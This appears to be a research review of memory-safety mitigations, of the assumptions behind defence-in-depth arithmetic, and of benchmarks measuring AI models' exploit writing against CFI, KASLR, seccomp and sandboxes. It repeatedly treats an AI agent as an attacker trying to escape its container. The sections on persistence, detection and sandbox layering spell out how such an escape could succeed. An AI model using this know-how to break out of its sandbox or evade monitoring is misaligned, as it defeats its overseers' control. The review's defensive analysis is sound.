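| Xpdf (document viewer) | Unknown | Yes | No |
| MySQL (database client) | Unknown | Yes | No |

Perfectly precise control-flow integrity (CFI) alone stopped none of the six attacks once the attacker controlled memory. Adding a shadow stack stopped three, but the attacker could still read secrets from the memory of all six programs. A "no" in the table generally means the researchers found no successful attack, but did not prove that none exists.

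Programs differ because their legitimate paths lead to different operations. In nginx, only a master process starts other programs, and the processes that handle visitors' requests have no permitted path to that operation. With a shadow stack, an attacker who takes over a request handler is confined to that process. But smbclient is designed to interpret a user's commands and pass them to a file server, so an attacker who controls its memory can have it send any command the user could. Carlini and colleagues write that in such a program CFI "adds no more value than a system call filter".

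They concluded that CFI is not secure without protection for returns, and that with a shadow stack it offers real but incomplete protection. *The Dynamics of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, a follow-up to Shacham's paper ten years later, reports that an attacker who studies a program while it runs can easily find reusable function calls despite the best defences of the time.

### Attacks that leave control flow legal

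All of these defences protect the addresses that determine which code a program runs next. In *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005) asked why attackers almost always targeted those addresses. They suspected that this was just the easiest method, and that attackers would turn to other data once defenders blocked it.

To test whether changing other data would work, they used known flaws in five network servers: two web servers and one server each for FTP, Telnet and SSH. Servers were a natural choice because 73 of the 87 memory corruption flaws in five years of security advisories were in software that offered remote services. In all five, changing ordinary data was enough to gain the server's privileges, the same level of access that a conventional exploit of the flaw would have given. The data included a cached user identity, the location of permitted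 programs, the text of a request and a flag recording whether someone had logged in. The servers had set or checked these values earlier and did not check them again before using them.

The SSH result is slightly weaker than the others because the attack program did not calculate a valid checksum. The team made the server skip the checksum test, although someone else had already published a way to calculate one. None of the five attacks made the target program take an illegal path, so neither CFI nor a shadow stack would have detected them. The same is true of the earlier isAdmin example.

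One early response, proposed in *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* (Castro, Costa and Harris, 2006), was to check the origin of data as well as the destination of jumps. Each time a program reads a value, it checks whether a legitimate instruction wrote that value. But programs read data constantly, and in *Block Oriented Programming* (2018), Ispoglou, AlBassam and colleagues wrote that they knew of no practical defence of this kind, because tracking the data slowed programs too much.

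Hu, Shinde and colleagues (2016) showed in *Data-Oriented Programming* that an attacker can sometimes use a single memory error to make a program carry out any computation in its own memory, while every jump remains legal. Defenders had believed that such attacks could only do simple things, such as flip a flag or leak a key.

"Data-Oriented Programming" examined nine Linux programs and found 7,518 short pieces of ordinary code that could serve as building blocks for an attack, along with 5,052 loops that might link them. Only 1,273 of the building blocks were confirmed to be reachable from known flaws. Eight of the programs had every type of building block needed for arbitrary computation, and two were confirmed to support it. The paper's three complete exploits all worked with W^X and ASLR on. One got around ASLR without sending any addresses over the network, one turned a server into a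 bot that took commands, and one changed memory permissions to defeat a particular implementation of CFI.

The gap between eight programs and two matters because having the parts is much easier than assembling them. A hijacked program can perform any computation the attacker likes, but its access to files and networks still depends on its privileges and the system calls it can make, so a sandbox around it can still help. Chong (2025) finds in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of the field, that the threat from these attacks has still not been adequately addressed.

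### Pointer authentication

Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, took a different approach in 2017 with pointer authentication. The processor attaches a short cryptographic code to an address and checks the code before the program uses the address. It calculates the code with a secret key that ordinary programs cannot read, so an attacker who changes the address must also supply the matching code. Apple has built the feature into its processors since 2018, and macOS uses it to protect return addresses and several other kinds of pointer.

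The code has to fit into the unused part of a 64-bit address, so it is only 11 to 31 bits long. A random guess at a *b*-bit code is right with probability 1/2ᵇ, which is 1 in 65,536 for a 16-bit code. A computer could try that many guesses in a short time, so designers relied on a wrong guess crashing the program. The restarted program has new keys, and the attacker has to begin again. Guessing a 16-bit code would therefore cause about 65,536 crashes on average, which an administrator would presumably notice.

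In *PACMAN*, Ravichandran, Na and colleagues (2022) found that a wrong guess does not have to cause a crash. Modern processors save time by carrying out instructions before they know whether the program will need them, and they discard the results if it does not. An error in discarded work causes no crash, but the work still affects how long later operations take, so an attacker can time those operations to learn whether a guess was right. Without a crash, the keys stay the same, and the attacker can find a 16-bit code in about 32,768 guesses on average.

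Ravichandran and colleagues demonstrated this on Apple's M1 processor, using an ordinary program to attack the operating system's kernel. They assumed that the kernel contained a memory corruption flaw and a suitable pattern of code, and that the attacker could run code on the machine and time it precisely. They added the flaw and the code pattern to the kernel themselves. MIT CSAIL's *The PACMAN Attack* (2022), the team's Q&A page, maintains that an attacker could find both in an unmodified kernel. Arm later found that nine of its processor designs were also vulnerable.

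The team knew of no real attacks that used PACMAN, but said that it leaves no logs. A software update can fix the memory flaw that the attack relies on, but not the weakness in the processor. The third assumption is the easiest for a sandboxed agent to meet, because the agent can already run code on the machine. A sandbox can make precise timing harder.

Other mitigations also depend on limiting guesses. When ASLR was new, 32-bit computers could provide only 16 to 20 bits of randomness, or about 65,000 to a million possible memory layouts. Chen and colleagues judged in 2005 that this was too little to stop a determined attacker. Ravichandran and colleagues give the same warning about any defence that combines a fairly small secret with a crash after each wrong guess.

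### Automation before language models

People designed all of these attacks, but researchers were trying to automate exploit writing long before language models could help. Ispoglou and colleagues credit Automatic Exploit Generation (Avgerinos and colleagues, 2011) as the first attempt to automate both finding flaws and writing exploits for them. It assumed the target had no defences, not even W^X or ASLR. Other tools automated parts of return-oriented programming by searching for fixed patterns of code. If a program lacked one of the patterns, a person had to finish the exploit.

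In 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven automated systems attacked and repaired software without human help. The organisers wrote the programs for the contest and ran them on a simplified operating system with only seven system calls. The winner, Mayhem, later came last in a contest against human teams.

Modern mitigations made exploits harder to automate. An attacker facing CFI and a shadow stack has to find a path through the whole program that both allow, and each step can disturb the results of the one before. Hu and colleagues could automatically find the building blocks for their data-oriented attacks, but there were far too many combinations to search, so they assembled the exploits partly by hand, guided by intuition.

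Ispoglou and colleagues also automated the assembly with a tool called BOPC, which takes a description of what the attacker wants and looks for a way to make the target program do it without leaving the control-flow graph. They proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, so BOPC uses rules of thumb to decide what to try first. They gave it 13 tasks on each of 10 programs, and it succeeded in 105 of the 130 cases (81%) under ideal CFI and a shadow stack.

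That figure makes BOPC look more powerful than it was. Seven of the tasks, such as setting a few processor registers or reading from memory, worked on all ten programs and account for 70 of the successes. On the other six tasks, BOPC succeeded in 35 of 60 cases, or 58%. Opening a command shell, the task closest to a real attack, worked on three of the ten programs. Five of the seven failures were in programs that never make the system call for starting another program. In the other two, BOPC ran out of time or found conditions it could not satisfy, so a solution may exist.

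The BOPC researchers also assumed a strong attacker, who could write anything anywhere in memory, repeatedly if necessary, and could read memory to get around ASLR. They chose the starting points in each program arbitrarily and used a debugger to imitate the flaw. BOPC therefore automated only the last part of an attack, after the attacker has found a vulnerability and used it to gain control of memory. The tool was sometimes fast. For nginx, it took 55 seconds to find a way to open a shell, after about 13 minutes of preparation that it could reuse for other tasks.

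### What the mitigations cost attackers

These studies also contain evidence that the mitigations helped. Chen and colleagues found their attacks harder to build than conventional ones because they had to understand each program in detail. They never managed to attack the mail server Sendmail, which they did not know well. On the FTP server, they first tried to get in without a password and failed because the flaw was reachable only after a successful login. Most of the sensitive data they considered was useless to them because the program reached the flaw either before it had stored the value or after it had used it. Two of their five attacks would have failed if programmers had made small changes to keep the data in use for less time.

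Some flaws became useless to attackers, as the Apache flaw in the table above did under CFI. Carlini and colleagues conclude that CFI with a shadow stack can make exploits significantly harder to write, because an attacker has to tailor each one to a particular application and can use only the system calls available to that application. Göktaş and colleagues accept that even coarse CFI makes attacks harder.

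None of these researchers measured the extra work, so their accounts are better evidence that bypasses became harder than of how much harder. Published research probably also makes mitigations look worse than they are, because a successful bypass becomes a paper, while a failed attempt like the one on Sendmail usually gets a sentence or nothing. Several of the studies also assumed that the attacker already controlled memory, which is hard to achieve in practice, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often a complete attack would work.

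Attacks also tend to take less effort over time. Chen and colleagues doubted that the need for detailed knowledge of a program would protect it for long. A determined attacker can learn how a popular program works, and can use a weakness in one web server as a guide to where to look in the next. They compared this with the overflow of a return address, which few people understood when the Morris worm spread in 1988 but which was routine by 2005. Return-oriented programming similarly went from one researcher's study of one library to a standard technique in seven years.

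Much of the work that the mitigations added for attackers was skilled labour, such as reading unfamiliar source code, working out which data mattered and fitting an exploit to one version of one program. This work delays attackers less if they are faster or can run many searches at once. But more labour does not help if the program has no path to the operation the attacker wants. For example, nginx's request handlers could not start another program, and five of BOPC's targets contained no call that would do so.

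But an attacker may not need to start a program. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that an attacker who controls the memory of Wireshark, one of those five, can write to any file the user can. They considered that as good as running arbitrary code, because the attacker can overwrite the file that lists who may log in to the machine.

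## What does defence in depth assume about the attacker?

The usual case for defence in depth assumes that the layers fail independently. If layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m*ᵢ, the attack then gets past all *n* layers with probability *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ. Three layers that each miss one attack in 100 would all miss the same attack only once in a million. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this arithmetic and the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

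Odds of one in a million are little comfort if the attacker can try a million times, so the case needs more than independence. It has five premises:

- The layers fail independently.
- Each attempt costs the attacker something.
- Few attackers know how to bypass the layers.
- The attacker does not know how the system is configured.
- Somebody notices failed attempts and responds.

How much each premise matters depends on what the layers are for. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, distinguishes a "blockade", which is supposed to keep every attacker out, from a "delay", in which every layer may eventually fail but slows the attacker until the defender steps in. A delay therefore needs someone watching for attacks, which a blockade can do without.

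### Independent failures

Suppose the three layers also share a flaw that lets an attacker past all of them, and that the chance of such a flaw is 1 in 1,000. The attacker's total chance is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001

or about 1,000 times the original figure. A fourth layer with the same flaw would barely change it. The shared flaw does not have to account for most failures, either. The beta-factor model, a standard tool in risk assessment, attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to a common cause. In this example a β of only 10% is enough, since a tenth of 1 in 100 is 1 in 1,000.

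Sandboxes often have such a common cause in the kernel, which enforces seccomp, namespaces and dropped Linux capabilities alike.

Layers can also fail together without sharing a flaw, because some attacks are hard for any layer to stop. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give a formula for two intrusion detectors, A and B, that applies equally to other layers:

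P(both miss) = *Q*ᴬ*Q*ᴮ + cov(θᴬ, θᴮ)

Here *Q* is a layer's average chance of missing an attack, and θ is its chance of missing a particular attack. The covariance is positive if the attacks that tend to get past A also tend to get past B.

For example, suppose 98% of attacks are ordinary and every layer stops them, while each layer has only a 50% chance of stopping each of the other 2%. Each layer still misses 1% of all attacks. But two layers both miss 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5% of attacks, which is 50 times the rate if their failures were independent. Three layers all miss 0.25%, which is 2,500 times the independent rate of one in a million. An agent that is unusually good at finding flaws is like one of the hard attacks, because every layer of its sandbox faces the same agent.

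Littlewood and Strigini judge claims of independence "rarely (if ever) correct". Much of the evidence comes from software that separate teams wrote to the same specification, hoping the versions would not fail on the same inputs. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) credits Knight and Leveson with evidence of high rates of common failure in software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that the independence assumption is untenable. The extra versions still helped, but less than multiplying their failure probabilities would predict.

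The covariance can also be negative, in which case the layers together stop more attacks than they would if they failed independently. Designers can aim for this by making each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others. For this purpose, a limit on network traffic behind a virtual machine is better than another check inside the same kernel.

### The price of an attempt

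If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

An attack that works on average once in 10,000 tries has about a 1% chance of working at least once in 100 tries, 10% in 1,000 and 63% in 10,000. A researcher who needed a week for each try would take almost 200 years to make 10,000.

Automated exploit search is much cheaper. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total, or less than $20 each. At that price, 10,000 runs would cost less than $200,000. But these runs were searches for flaws, and an attempt at a complete escape could cost more.

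More layers can make up for more attempts. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, extends the formula to *n* independent layers that each fail with probability *p*:

*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

where *L* is the chance of at least one breach. Each added layer lets the defender withstand 1/*p* times as many attempts at roughly the same risk. In one of Lohn's examples, ten weak layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the risk from five attackers at about 0.1%. Holding the risk there against five million attackers would take 27 layers. Lohn finds this encouraging, since a million times as many attackers require fewer than three times as many layers. But few sandboxes have room for 27 layers, and independence is hard enough to achieve with three.

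The 63% figure assumes that every try has an independent chance of success, but a flaw in a sandbox is either there or not. Suppose one sandbox in 100 has a flaw that one try in 100 will find, and the others have none. The average success rate per try is still 1 in 10,000, but an attacker who makes 10,000 tries against one randomly chosen sandbox now gets through only about 1% of the time, because the other 99% of sandboxes have no flaw to find.

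Attempts by copies of the same model may also be too similar to count as separate attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues told each copy to concentrate on a different file, partly so that the copies would not find the same bug hundreds of times. Lohn's 2019 paper treats similarity between attackers as an advantage for defenders, because a layer that stops one attacker is likely to stop the next. Assigning the copies different files is a simple way to reduce that advantage.

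### Scarce knowledge

Many ways around mitigations are public. *Take a Deep Step into Linux Kernel Hardening Effectiveness* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares 121 public exploits for 102 Linux kernel flaws with 51 protections. Together, the exploits got past 31 of the protections. None got past the other 20, although secret exploits might defeat some of those too.

The failures fell into three groups. Attackers switched the protection off or tampered with something it relied on in 20 cases, broke an assumption behind it in 10, and learned or controlled the information it used for its checks in 5. Some protections failed in more than one way. A human attacker needs years to learn this material, but much of it may be in a language model's training data. When Carlini, Cheng and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a set of known Linux flaws, it referred to published exploit walkthroughs in a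 few cases.

Published knowledge also helps defenders, who can see which protections have failed and choose others. But if a known bypass of a layer still works, defenders should not judge that layer's strength by the skill the first attacker needed to get past it.

### Hidden configuration

An agent inside a sandbox can often find out which protections it faces by running a few ordinary commands, while an outsider attacking a company may have to guess. Much of the software that confines the agent is also open source. The main things left to hide are secret values, such as stack canaries and the kernel's location in memory.

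A secret helps only if it is hard to guess. Linux can randomly shift the position of the kernel's stack on each system call, but according to Hu, Ding and colleagues the shift has only 5 bits of randomness, or 32 possible positions. An attacker who guessed blindly 95 times would have about a 95% chance of being right at least once. Hu, Ding and colleagues note that repeated tries can defeat this protection unless the administrator has set the machine to halt after a kernel error.

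Randomising the kernel's stack offset is meant to make exploits harder, but it can also help an attacker. Horn (2025), in *abusing CONFIG_RANDOMIZE_KSTACK_OFFSET to assist with exploitation*, reported that it helped an exploit get from a sandboxed process in the Chrome browser to control of the kernel's page tables. Multiplying the layers' failure rates assumes that a new layer at worst does nothing, but layers can interact in ways that make an attack easier.

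### Noticed failures

Guessing often leaves traces. Göktaş, Razavi and colleagues (2020), in *Speculative Probing*, describe attackers who have no leaked address and instead probe a program's memory repeatedly, learning from the crashes. A defender can see those crashes too. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the defender notices each failure with probability *d* and then stops the attacker for good. A try can end in success, in a noticed failure or in an unnoticed one, after which the attacker tries again. The chance of success before notice is therefore

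*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

The table shows the results for an attack that works once in 1,000 tries.

| Chance of noticing each failure | Chance that the attacker succeeds first |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0 | 100%, given unlimited tries |

Detecting one in ten failed attempts is enough to limit an attacker with otherwise unlimited tries to about a 1% chance of success. Detection is therefore the best defence against a persistent attacker, because each failed attempt gives the defender another chance to catch them.

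However, the defender has to do more than end the session. If an operator shuts down 100 agents one after another but changes nothing else, the chance that at least one escapes before it is shut down is again about 63%. The formula also applies only to failures that the defender could see. An attacker with a copy of the sandbox software can fail thousands of times on another machine, then make a single attempt on the defender's machine.

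### Learning between attempts

So far, an attacker who fails has learned nothing. Lohn's 2025 paper also considers attackers who do learn, so that a layer stays broken once they have found a way through it. The average number of failures before the attacker has beaten all *n* layers is then

*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If three layers each give way once in 100 tries, an attacker that learns needs 300 tries on average, 297 of which fail. Without learning, it would have to beat all three in the same try, which takes a million tries on average. Learning removes almost all of the benefit of multiplying the layers' odds, provided that the attacker can work on the layers one at a time and tell which one has given way.

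Detection can restore some of that benefit, though less than Lohn calculates. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, each of which takes 20 tries to break on average, and the defender notices 5% of tries. Lohn puts the chance of at least one breach below 5%, but the calculation gives every attacker the average number of failures. In reality some attackers get lucky early, before anyone notices them. Applying the formula from the previous section to each layer gives a single attacker a chance of

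[0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05)]¹⁵ ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. With 100,000 attackers, at least one breach is about 99% likely, and the defender would need 22 layers to bring that below 5%. Lohn's broader point survives, since the number of layers still grows far more slowly than the number of attackers.

The model leaves out one factor that helps attackers and one that helps the defender. Attackers may share what they learn, as copies of one AI model could easily do if they had a common set of notes. A defender who repairs a flaw after catching one attacker also stops all the others from using it.

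### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues suggest separating protections that add friction from those that are hard barriers. Friction makes an exploit tedious but not impossible, and a model running at large scale gets through tedious work quickly. The team expects hard barriers, such as W^X and kernel address randomisation (KASLR), to remain important.

Google's security research team, Project Zero (2026), describes an attack on a Pixel phone in which friction changed the researcher's approach. The researcher wrote that one possible step was "quite tedious and is not really my idea of a fun time", and so looked for an easier way. An agent would not have that reason to avoid a tedious step.

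The distinction is useful, but KASLR doesn't fit it neatly. KASLR can stop an attacker who has found only a flaw that allows writing to kernel memory, but a second flaw that reveals the kernel's location lets the attacker get past it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues use KASLR to explain why exploits need several flaws, and report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview chained two to four flaws in the Linux kernel. KASLR's strength as a barrier depends on how hard the second flaw is to find, and with automated search, finding flaws takes less effort.

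KASLR is a statistical defence, and on some devices an attacker does not need a second flaw to defeat it. Google Project Zero's *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025) found that two design choices made the location of kernel data on Pixel phones predictable. It concludes that nobody should trust KASLR to stop a local attacker, one who can already run code on the machine, but that it still matters against a remote one. An agent in an ordinary container is a local attacker because its code runs on the host's kernel.

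W^X is closer to a true hard barrier, because an attacker cannot make a data page executable by guessing. Return-oriented programming bypasses W^X without making any data executable. KASLR is better described as a conditional barrier, because it is hard only while the attacker can't find out where the kernel is in memory.

### Inventiveness and persistence

Inventiveness and persistence can undermine different assumptions behind defence in depth. Inventiveness is the discovery of a new technique, such as return-oriented programming. Persistence is trying known techniques repeatedly, with little effort per attempt, to find one that works on a particular target.

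Persistence mainly undermines the assumption that each attempt takes substantial time or effort, and it weakens any secret that an attacker can guess or find a way to leak. Combined with wide reading, it also makes knowledge of bypasses less scarce. Inventiveness is the greater threat to the assumption that layers fail independently, because a new technique may defeat several layers that seemed unrelated, and nobody can estimate the chance of that in advance. Inventiveness also makes attacks harder to notice, since monitoring often looks for familiar patterns.

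The evidence from Mythos Preview is mostly about persistence. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues describe its techniques as well understood, although the flaws it found and the ways it combined them were new. They add that most human exploit writers do not invent techniques either. This evidence covers one model in April 2026, and later models may be more inventive. But several assumptions behind layering already fail against an attacker that is fast and persistent and knows many existing techniques, even if it invents none.

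### Longer chains and more time

Defenders of layering can reply, with good evidence, that layers still force attackers to find more flaws. Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's defence in depth.

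Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that one serious bug is usually not enough to compromise the browser, because an attacker also has to get out of a sandboxed process. Researchers had found several ways out that relied on altering shared objects in a more privileged part of Firefox. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default instead of fixing each escape separately. It later saw in its logs that models had tried this route many times and failed each time. Repeated attempts did not help because the design change had removed the whole class of attack.

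Forcing an attacker to chain more flaws together helps the defender most when each flaw is hard to find. If the attacker has a 50% chance of finding each flaw it needs, a chain of four succeeds about 6% of the time. If the chance rises to 95% for each flaw, the chain succeeds 81% of the time, and requiring the extra flaws adds little protection.

The other reply is that layers delay the attacker. Under the rule of thumb in Lohn's 2019 paper, the number of layers must exceed the time it takes to discover the attacker divided by the time it takes the attacker to break a layer. If discovery takes ten days and each layer takes two days to break, the defender needs more than five layers. If the attacker breaks each layer in two hours, the defender needs more than 120, unless discovery also gets faster. Defenders can slow some steps directly, for instance by limiting the rate of file transfers,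 locking an account after repeated failures, or requiring a person's approval for risky actions, which even a faster model has to wait for.

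## How well do current models write exploits when mitigations are switched on?

The strongest AI models can now write working exploits for widely used software with its usual mitigations on, although those mitigations still stop many of their attempts. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* described five attacks that an unreleased research model had built. One ran code in Chrome after a single click by the user, and another ran code on Linux without any click. The other three were an attack on Safari, a bypass of the Android lock screen and a remote denial-of-service attack on Windows.

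The newest success-rate figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. The model attacked known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, with several defences on, and took full control of the engine in 222 of 410 runs. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which is better at finding bugs, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

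The defences listed for the September test do not include control-flow integrity (CFI), a shadow stack or seccomp. An experiment from January 2026 combined all three, but on a much smaller program and with older models.

### All the mitigations at once

In that experiment, described in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Their target was QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, which contained a zero-day that another of Heelan's agents had found. Nobody had published an exploit for it, so the agents had to read the source code and experiment until they could use the flaw to control the program's memory.

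Heelan set six scenarios with different mitigations, restrictions and goals. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes). Using all 30 million cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four, usually in less than an hour.

In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a particular piece of text to a particular file. It faced these protections:

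- address space layout randomisation (ASLR) and non-executable memory
- full RELRO, which makes a program's table of library addresses read-only
- fine-grained CFI on the QuickJS program
- a shadow stack enforced by the processor
- a seccomp filter that stopped the program from starting a shell
- a version of QuickJS without any functions for using files or the operating system

GPT-5.2 succeeded after just over three hours and 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, and the total was closer to $150 including the other agents Heelan ran in parallel.

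The protections left a gap that the agent could use, because the seccomp filter blocked shells but still let the process write files. Removing file functions from a scripting language restricts a script only until it corrupts the interpreter's memory, as in the Lua example earlier. CFI and the shadow stack made it harder, but not impossible, to get from the flaw to an operation that the kernel still allowed. If the filter had also stopped the process from opening files, GPT-5.2 would have had to attack the kernel or another program to reach its goal.

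In Heelan's tests, GPT-5.2 therefore bypassed mitigations inside one process, but it did not break out of a container or a virtual machine. QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and Heelan cautions that success against those engines would have to be shown separately.

Heelan expects the number of exploits a group can write to be limited by how many tokens it can afford, and no longer by how many hackers it employs. This requires an agent that can search for a solution without human help and a fast, accurate way to check whether it has found one. Exploit writing suits this well because an exploit either gains the forbidden access or does not. As the tasks got harder, Heelan could keep finding solutions by spending more, and the budget ran out before more spending stopped helping.

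The argument is weaker for attacks the agent cannot rehearse on a copy of the target, because a wrong move on a live network can alert the defender and end the attack.

### The same flaws with defences off and on

Six scenarios built on one flaw are weak evidence of how often mitigations work. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, the agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to run code with privileges it should not have and read a secret. A separate AI judge checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

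Wang and colleagues first ran every task with the optional defences off, then repeated the successful ones with the defences on. The two strongest models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Target | Mythos Preview: off | On | Share that survived | GPT-5.5: off | On | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 23% | 71 | 10 | 14% |
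| V8 | 38 | 17 | 45% | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 25% | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 29% | 120 | 21 | 18% |

Mitigations removed most of both models' successes, and an even larger share of weaker models' successes. GPT-5.4 fell from 54 successes to 3, a survival rate of 6%. The other four models had 38 successes in total with defences off and none with defences on. At Mythos Preview's survival rate, about 11 of those 38 would have remained. The same mitigations can therefore seem to stop almost every exploit when tested with one model, yet let many through a model or two later.

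GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel and Mythos Preview did better on V8. With defences off, 56 targets were exploited only by Mythos Preview and 26 only by GPT-5.5, so an attacker with access to both models could exploit more targets than with either one alone.

#### What the survival rates leave out

The drop may overstate the effect of the mitigations, because each task got only one attempt. If a model solves each task half the time, it will fail about half of the tasks it solved before when it tries them again, even if nothing else changes. Two hours was also too short for some tasks. In a separate six-hour run, Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour.

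The scoring also leaves out exploits that used a flaw other than the intended one. With defences off, Mythos Preview captured the secret 226 times but used the intended flaw only 157 times. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 210 and 120. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases, it decided that the assigned flaw was useless and searched the program for another. Excluding these exploits makes the models easier to compare, but the owner of a sandbox would not care which flaw the agent used.

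However, the agents did not have to find the first flaw, and they ran without the safety filters that companies normally apply. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. In 88% of cases, the filters stopped it before it used any tools.

#### Which defences the test covered

For ordinary programs, the researchers could switch ASLR and stack canaries on and off. For V8, they could switch ASLR and the V8 heap sandbox. The heap sandbox is a protection inside the engine that replaces memory addresses in JavaScript objects with entries in a table, so that a corrupted object cannot point to arbitrary memory. For the kernel, they could switch kernel address randomisation (KASLR) and access to user namespaces.

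CFI, shadow stacks and seccomp filters are not on that list, so the survival rates don't measure how much those protections would add. Heelan's experiment tested them on a single flaw.

The kernel figure also combines two effects. KASLR makes a flaw harder to exploit, while blocking user namespaces prevents a process from reaching some of the kernel's code. Some exploits may have failed because they couldn't reach the flaw, in which case a better exploit for the same flaw would also have failed.

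The kernel tasks are nevertheless the ones most like an escape from a container. The agent's process runs in a sandbox with restricted privileges and namespaces, and it can read the secret only by breaking through the kernel. With defences on, GPT-5.5 exploited 8 of 193 kernel flaws (about 4%). If each flaw independently carried that chance of success, an agent that knew of 17 unpatched kernel flaws would have slightly better than even odds of exploiting at least one. At GPT-5.5's average of about $35 per task with defences off, 17 attempts would cost around $600. These estimates are rough, since real unpatched flaws could be much easier or harder to exploit than those in the benchmark.

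#### How the defences failed and held

When agents got past a defence, one of its known assumptions had usually failed. ASLR relies on attackers needing a whole address, but some exploits needed only a small part of one, which left few possibilities to guess. The V8 heap sandbox relies on nothing inside it being able to control code that runs outside it, but researchers had already published exceptions. Some kernel exploits used side effects of the processor's work to find the layout that KASLR hides.

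In other cases the defences held. GPT-5.4 started one V8 task with a bug report that seemed almost worthless, because the bug crashed a debugging version of the engine but caused only a harmless error in the normal one. GPT-5.4 managed to turn the bug into code execution when the defences were off, but not when they were on.

### Newer models against V8

ExploitBench, a benchmark by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, covers only 41 flaws, all in V8, but keeps the heap sandbox, ASLR and stack canaries on. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has 300 turns to write an exploit. The benchmark tests for 16 achievements, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. It also replays exploits with different memory layouts, so a model cannot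 pass by copying an address it saw earlier.

Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 managed two, and only with OpenAI's own harness, while no other model managed any. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that older tests did not show this gap because both models scored close to the maximum.

Mythos 5.1 later succeeded in 222 of 410 runs (54%), while Mythos Preview had succeeded on 21 of 41 flaws (51%). The improvement may be larger than the difference between these percentages, because one counts runs and the other counts flaws. Mythos Preview had six runs at each flaw, and one success was enough for the flaw to count. It therefore succeeded in at most 126 of its 246 runs, or 51%. Mythos 5.1 had ten runs at each flaw, so its 222 successes must cover at least 23 flaws, and probably more.

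OpenAI's models have also improved. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* relays scores that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.5% for that model, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Mythos 5. The scores include credit for partial progress, so they do not show how many complete exploits GPT-5.6 Sol wrote.

Some failures in these tests happen because the model stops early, which a persistent operator can fix with a line of text. In one version of ExploitBench, the harness tells a model to keep going if it gives up with turns to spare. That raised Mythos 5.1's average from 11.80 achievements to 12.61. GPT-5.5's average rose from 4.30 to 5.51, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided that a flaw was unusable and quit. It spent an average of 14 minutes on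 each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6.

A full exploit in ExploitBench gives the attacker control of the V8 process, which in a browser is roughly one tab. The attacker would still have to escape the separate sandbox the browser puts around that process. The benchmark therefore tests one stage of an attack on a layered system.

Without that outer sandbox and some other defences, Mythos 5.1 rarely fails. In a test with flaws from Firefox 147, it had to read a secret and copy it to a place that JavaScript cannot normally reach. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. In March, *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote only two Firefox exploits in hundreds of tries, also with some of the browser's defences removed.

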